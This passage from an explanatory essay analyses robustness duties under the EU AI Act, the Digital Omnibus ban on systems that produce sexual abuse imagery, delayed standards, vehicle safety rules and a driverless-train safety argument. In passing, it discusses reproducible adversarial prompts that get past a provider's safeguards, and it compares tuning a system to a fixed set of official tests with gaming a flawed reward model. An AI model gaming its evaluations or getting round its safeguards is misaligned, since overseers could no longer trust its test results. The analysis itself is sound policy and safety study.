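
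Article 15 also leaves open whether a system must be robust in every case or only in most cases. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" without setting a failure rate, and security measures only have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". But Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the provider tested for, so every high-risk system will come with some robustness claim.

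These duties apply to the finished system, so a reward model that developers use only during training seems to matter legally only through its effects on that system. Paragraph 4 does address a related problem in systems that keep learning after release. Their providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs and distort later results.

### A rule about reproducible failures

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats constructed inputs differently. It amended the AI Act to ban certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

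The rule covers systems intended to produce the output it restricts. It also covers other systems if that output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and the provider must correct misuse that people observe or report.

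A prompt found by adversarial search can count against the provider if other people can repeat the result with the ordinary product. A one-off output probably would not count, nor would one that requires extensive changes to the model. The set of relevant inputs also grows over time, because the provider becomes responsible for an unforeseen trick once someone reports it. This fits Goodfellow's view that the most important errors for security are those attackers can easily find and repeat.

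According to a recital in the law's explanatory introduction, measures are acceptable under the rule if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

### Delayed dates and unfinished standards

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

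| High-risk systems | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies can keep selling new units of an exempt model.

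The European Parliament and Council partly blame the delay on late standards. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists separate requests for robustness and cybersecurity standards, so the technical work keeps Article 15's division between the two.

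Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a quality management standard published in 2026, but the standards for risk management and cybersecurity are still drafts. The cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry stage, when national members can comment, in May 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282*. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its enquiry goes well and deal with any comments in the next version. The first edition may therefore appear without a correction even if an expert points out that the draft ignores an important kind of input.

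A high-risk system will also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it satisfies the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The AI Act still requires the provider to deal with errors and faults.

### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and trains. The EU plans to add matching requirements to its transport laws instead. Vehicle engineers already limit the situations a system has to handle by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work. An ODD may specify types of road, speeds, weather and light.

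UN Regulation No. 157 applies this approach to automated lane keeping. It covers driving on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system must not cause "any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable" while it is switched on. "Any" is strict, but the rule covers only collisions that meet both conditions. The regulation's guidance uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to judge which collisions are preventable. If another car cuts in so closely that this driver could not brake in time, the collision may be foreseeable but not preventable.

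ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. Engineers who follow it look for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about, so searching for failures is part of ordinary safety work. Cyberattacks are covered by other standards.

### A safety argument for a driverless train

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show how engineers can justify leaving adversarial attacks out of a robustness claim. Their example is a driverless regional train with a camera and a model that marks which pixels show the track. They begin with an international standard that defines robustness as keeping up the intended performance "under any circumstances". Nobody could test that, so they replace it with three goals:

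- to justify treating adversarial attacks as irrelevant to this train;
- to show that the track detector copes with the difficult conditions in the ODD;
- to search for unknown conditions that cause failures and show that the detector handles them.

For the second goal, the team lists sensor noise, poor light, bad weather, dirt or damage on the lens, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. The requirement is

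PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i,

where Dᵢ is a set of images showing condition i, PI is the detector's performance on that set, and vᵢ is a threshold that reflects how likely and how serious the condition is. The suggested score measures how well the marked area overlaps with the real track, from 0 to 1.

The requirement applies to every condition, but within each condition it tests only the average score. Suppose the threshold for fog is 0.90. A detector that scores 0.95 on each of 99 foggy images and misses the track completely on the hundredth averages 0.94 and passes. Whether that is safe depends on what the rest of the train does when the detector fails.

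Real images of rare conditions are scarce, so the team proposes altering ordinary ones. The developers then have to show that the model performs about equally well on real and artificial images and that its internal activations are similar for both.

The argument for leaving out attacks has two premises:

1. Adversarial inputs reach the detector only if somebody makes them on purpose.
2. The chance that anybody will do so is negligible.

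The exclusion depends mainly on the second premise, which comes from the train's risk analysis. Schnitzer and colleagues also say that researchers still dispute the benefits of adversarial testing, but this gives the exclusion little further support, because doubts about the tests would not make the train any safer if attacks were likely.

As with the stop sign, a saboteur has easier options, such as blocking the track, which is a good argument for the second premise. But the train runs in an open environment, where people can put up posters or paint walls near the line, and the exclusion covers patterns like these as well as changes to individual pixels.

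"Negligible" also needs a numerical definition. Suppose the safety target allows one catastrophic failure per 100 million hours and the fleet runs for 100,000 hours a year. The target then allows one failure every 1,000 years, so even one successful attack every 500 years would be too many.

The premise could become false without any change to the train. Somebody might attack a similar system or publish a pattern that works from beside the track. Many operators might buy the same detector, which would make a single successful pattern more useful to an attacker. However, the paper assigns this argument to the modelling stage of development, and it requires the team that approves the argument to have expertise in safety, AI and railways, but doesn't explicitly require expertise in security. A better requirement would include a security expert and a list of events that trigger a new review.

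The paper's unstated first premise can also be false, because graffiti or shadows might trigger the same weakness by accident. Even if the engineers are right to ignore attackers, they can still use adversarial search to look for the unknown conditions in their third goal.

Schnitzer and colleagues present the train as an illustration and don't claim that their evidence would be enough for a real train. Their method also doesn't estimate the probability of harm. Its main advantage is that it makes the exclusion a separate claim that others can examine and reject.

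### Is the robustness duty too vague to test?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that Article 15 gives providers too little guidance because it names no metrics or acceptable thresholds. They compare two published studies of medical image classifiers. One tested a kidney cancer classifier against six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest x-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both studies measured how far performance fell, but a good result in one would be almost no evidence of the other kind of robustness. Under Article 15, a provider that ran either kind of test could say that it had tested for robustness.

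The only robustness standard that the EU had adopted when Tamponi and colleagues wrote was a general overview of methods for neural networks. They propose adding more specific layers:

- General standards would set common terms and principles.
- Standards for each field would list the disturbances that matter there and link them to the use, the data and the type of model.
- A public repository would recommend tests and benchmarks, and providers could suggest new ones as technology changes.

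This would help most with deciding which inputs to test. A hospital could no longer choose between testing for attacks and testing on new patient populations based on which test was easier to pass. But somebody would still have to set the acceptable failure rate and decide which rare disturbances to include.

More detailed standards can also lead developers to improve a system's score on an official metric while making the system worse in other ways. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) warn of this risk in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the AI Act assumes both that every requirement has an accurate metric and that changing a system to satisfy the metric does no other harm. The second assumption is doubtful for robustness, since adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Of the 74 research papers they reviewed, 62 tried to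 improve an additional metric, such as one for fairness or robustness, but only 48 checked how this affected other metrics.

Tuning a system to a fixed list of official tests resembles training a policy on a flawed reward model, with the tests as the reward. A repository that keeps adding new tests would make such tuning harder. Regulators could also keep some tests secret, but providers would then find it harder to know whether they comply.

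Other critics think the law is already too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus delayed the excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them. Both complaints can be true, because a company that doesn't know which tests will satisfy a regulator may run many unnecessary ones.

Choosing the tests also gives standards bodies a great deal of power. Roth and colleagues question whether this arrangement adequately protects people harmed by AI systems, since compliance with a standard can make it much harder to win a claim for damages. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the watchdog for EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters particularly for robustness because it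 can be hard to notice that a finished standard leaves out some kind of input.
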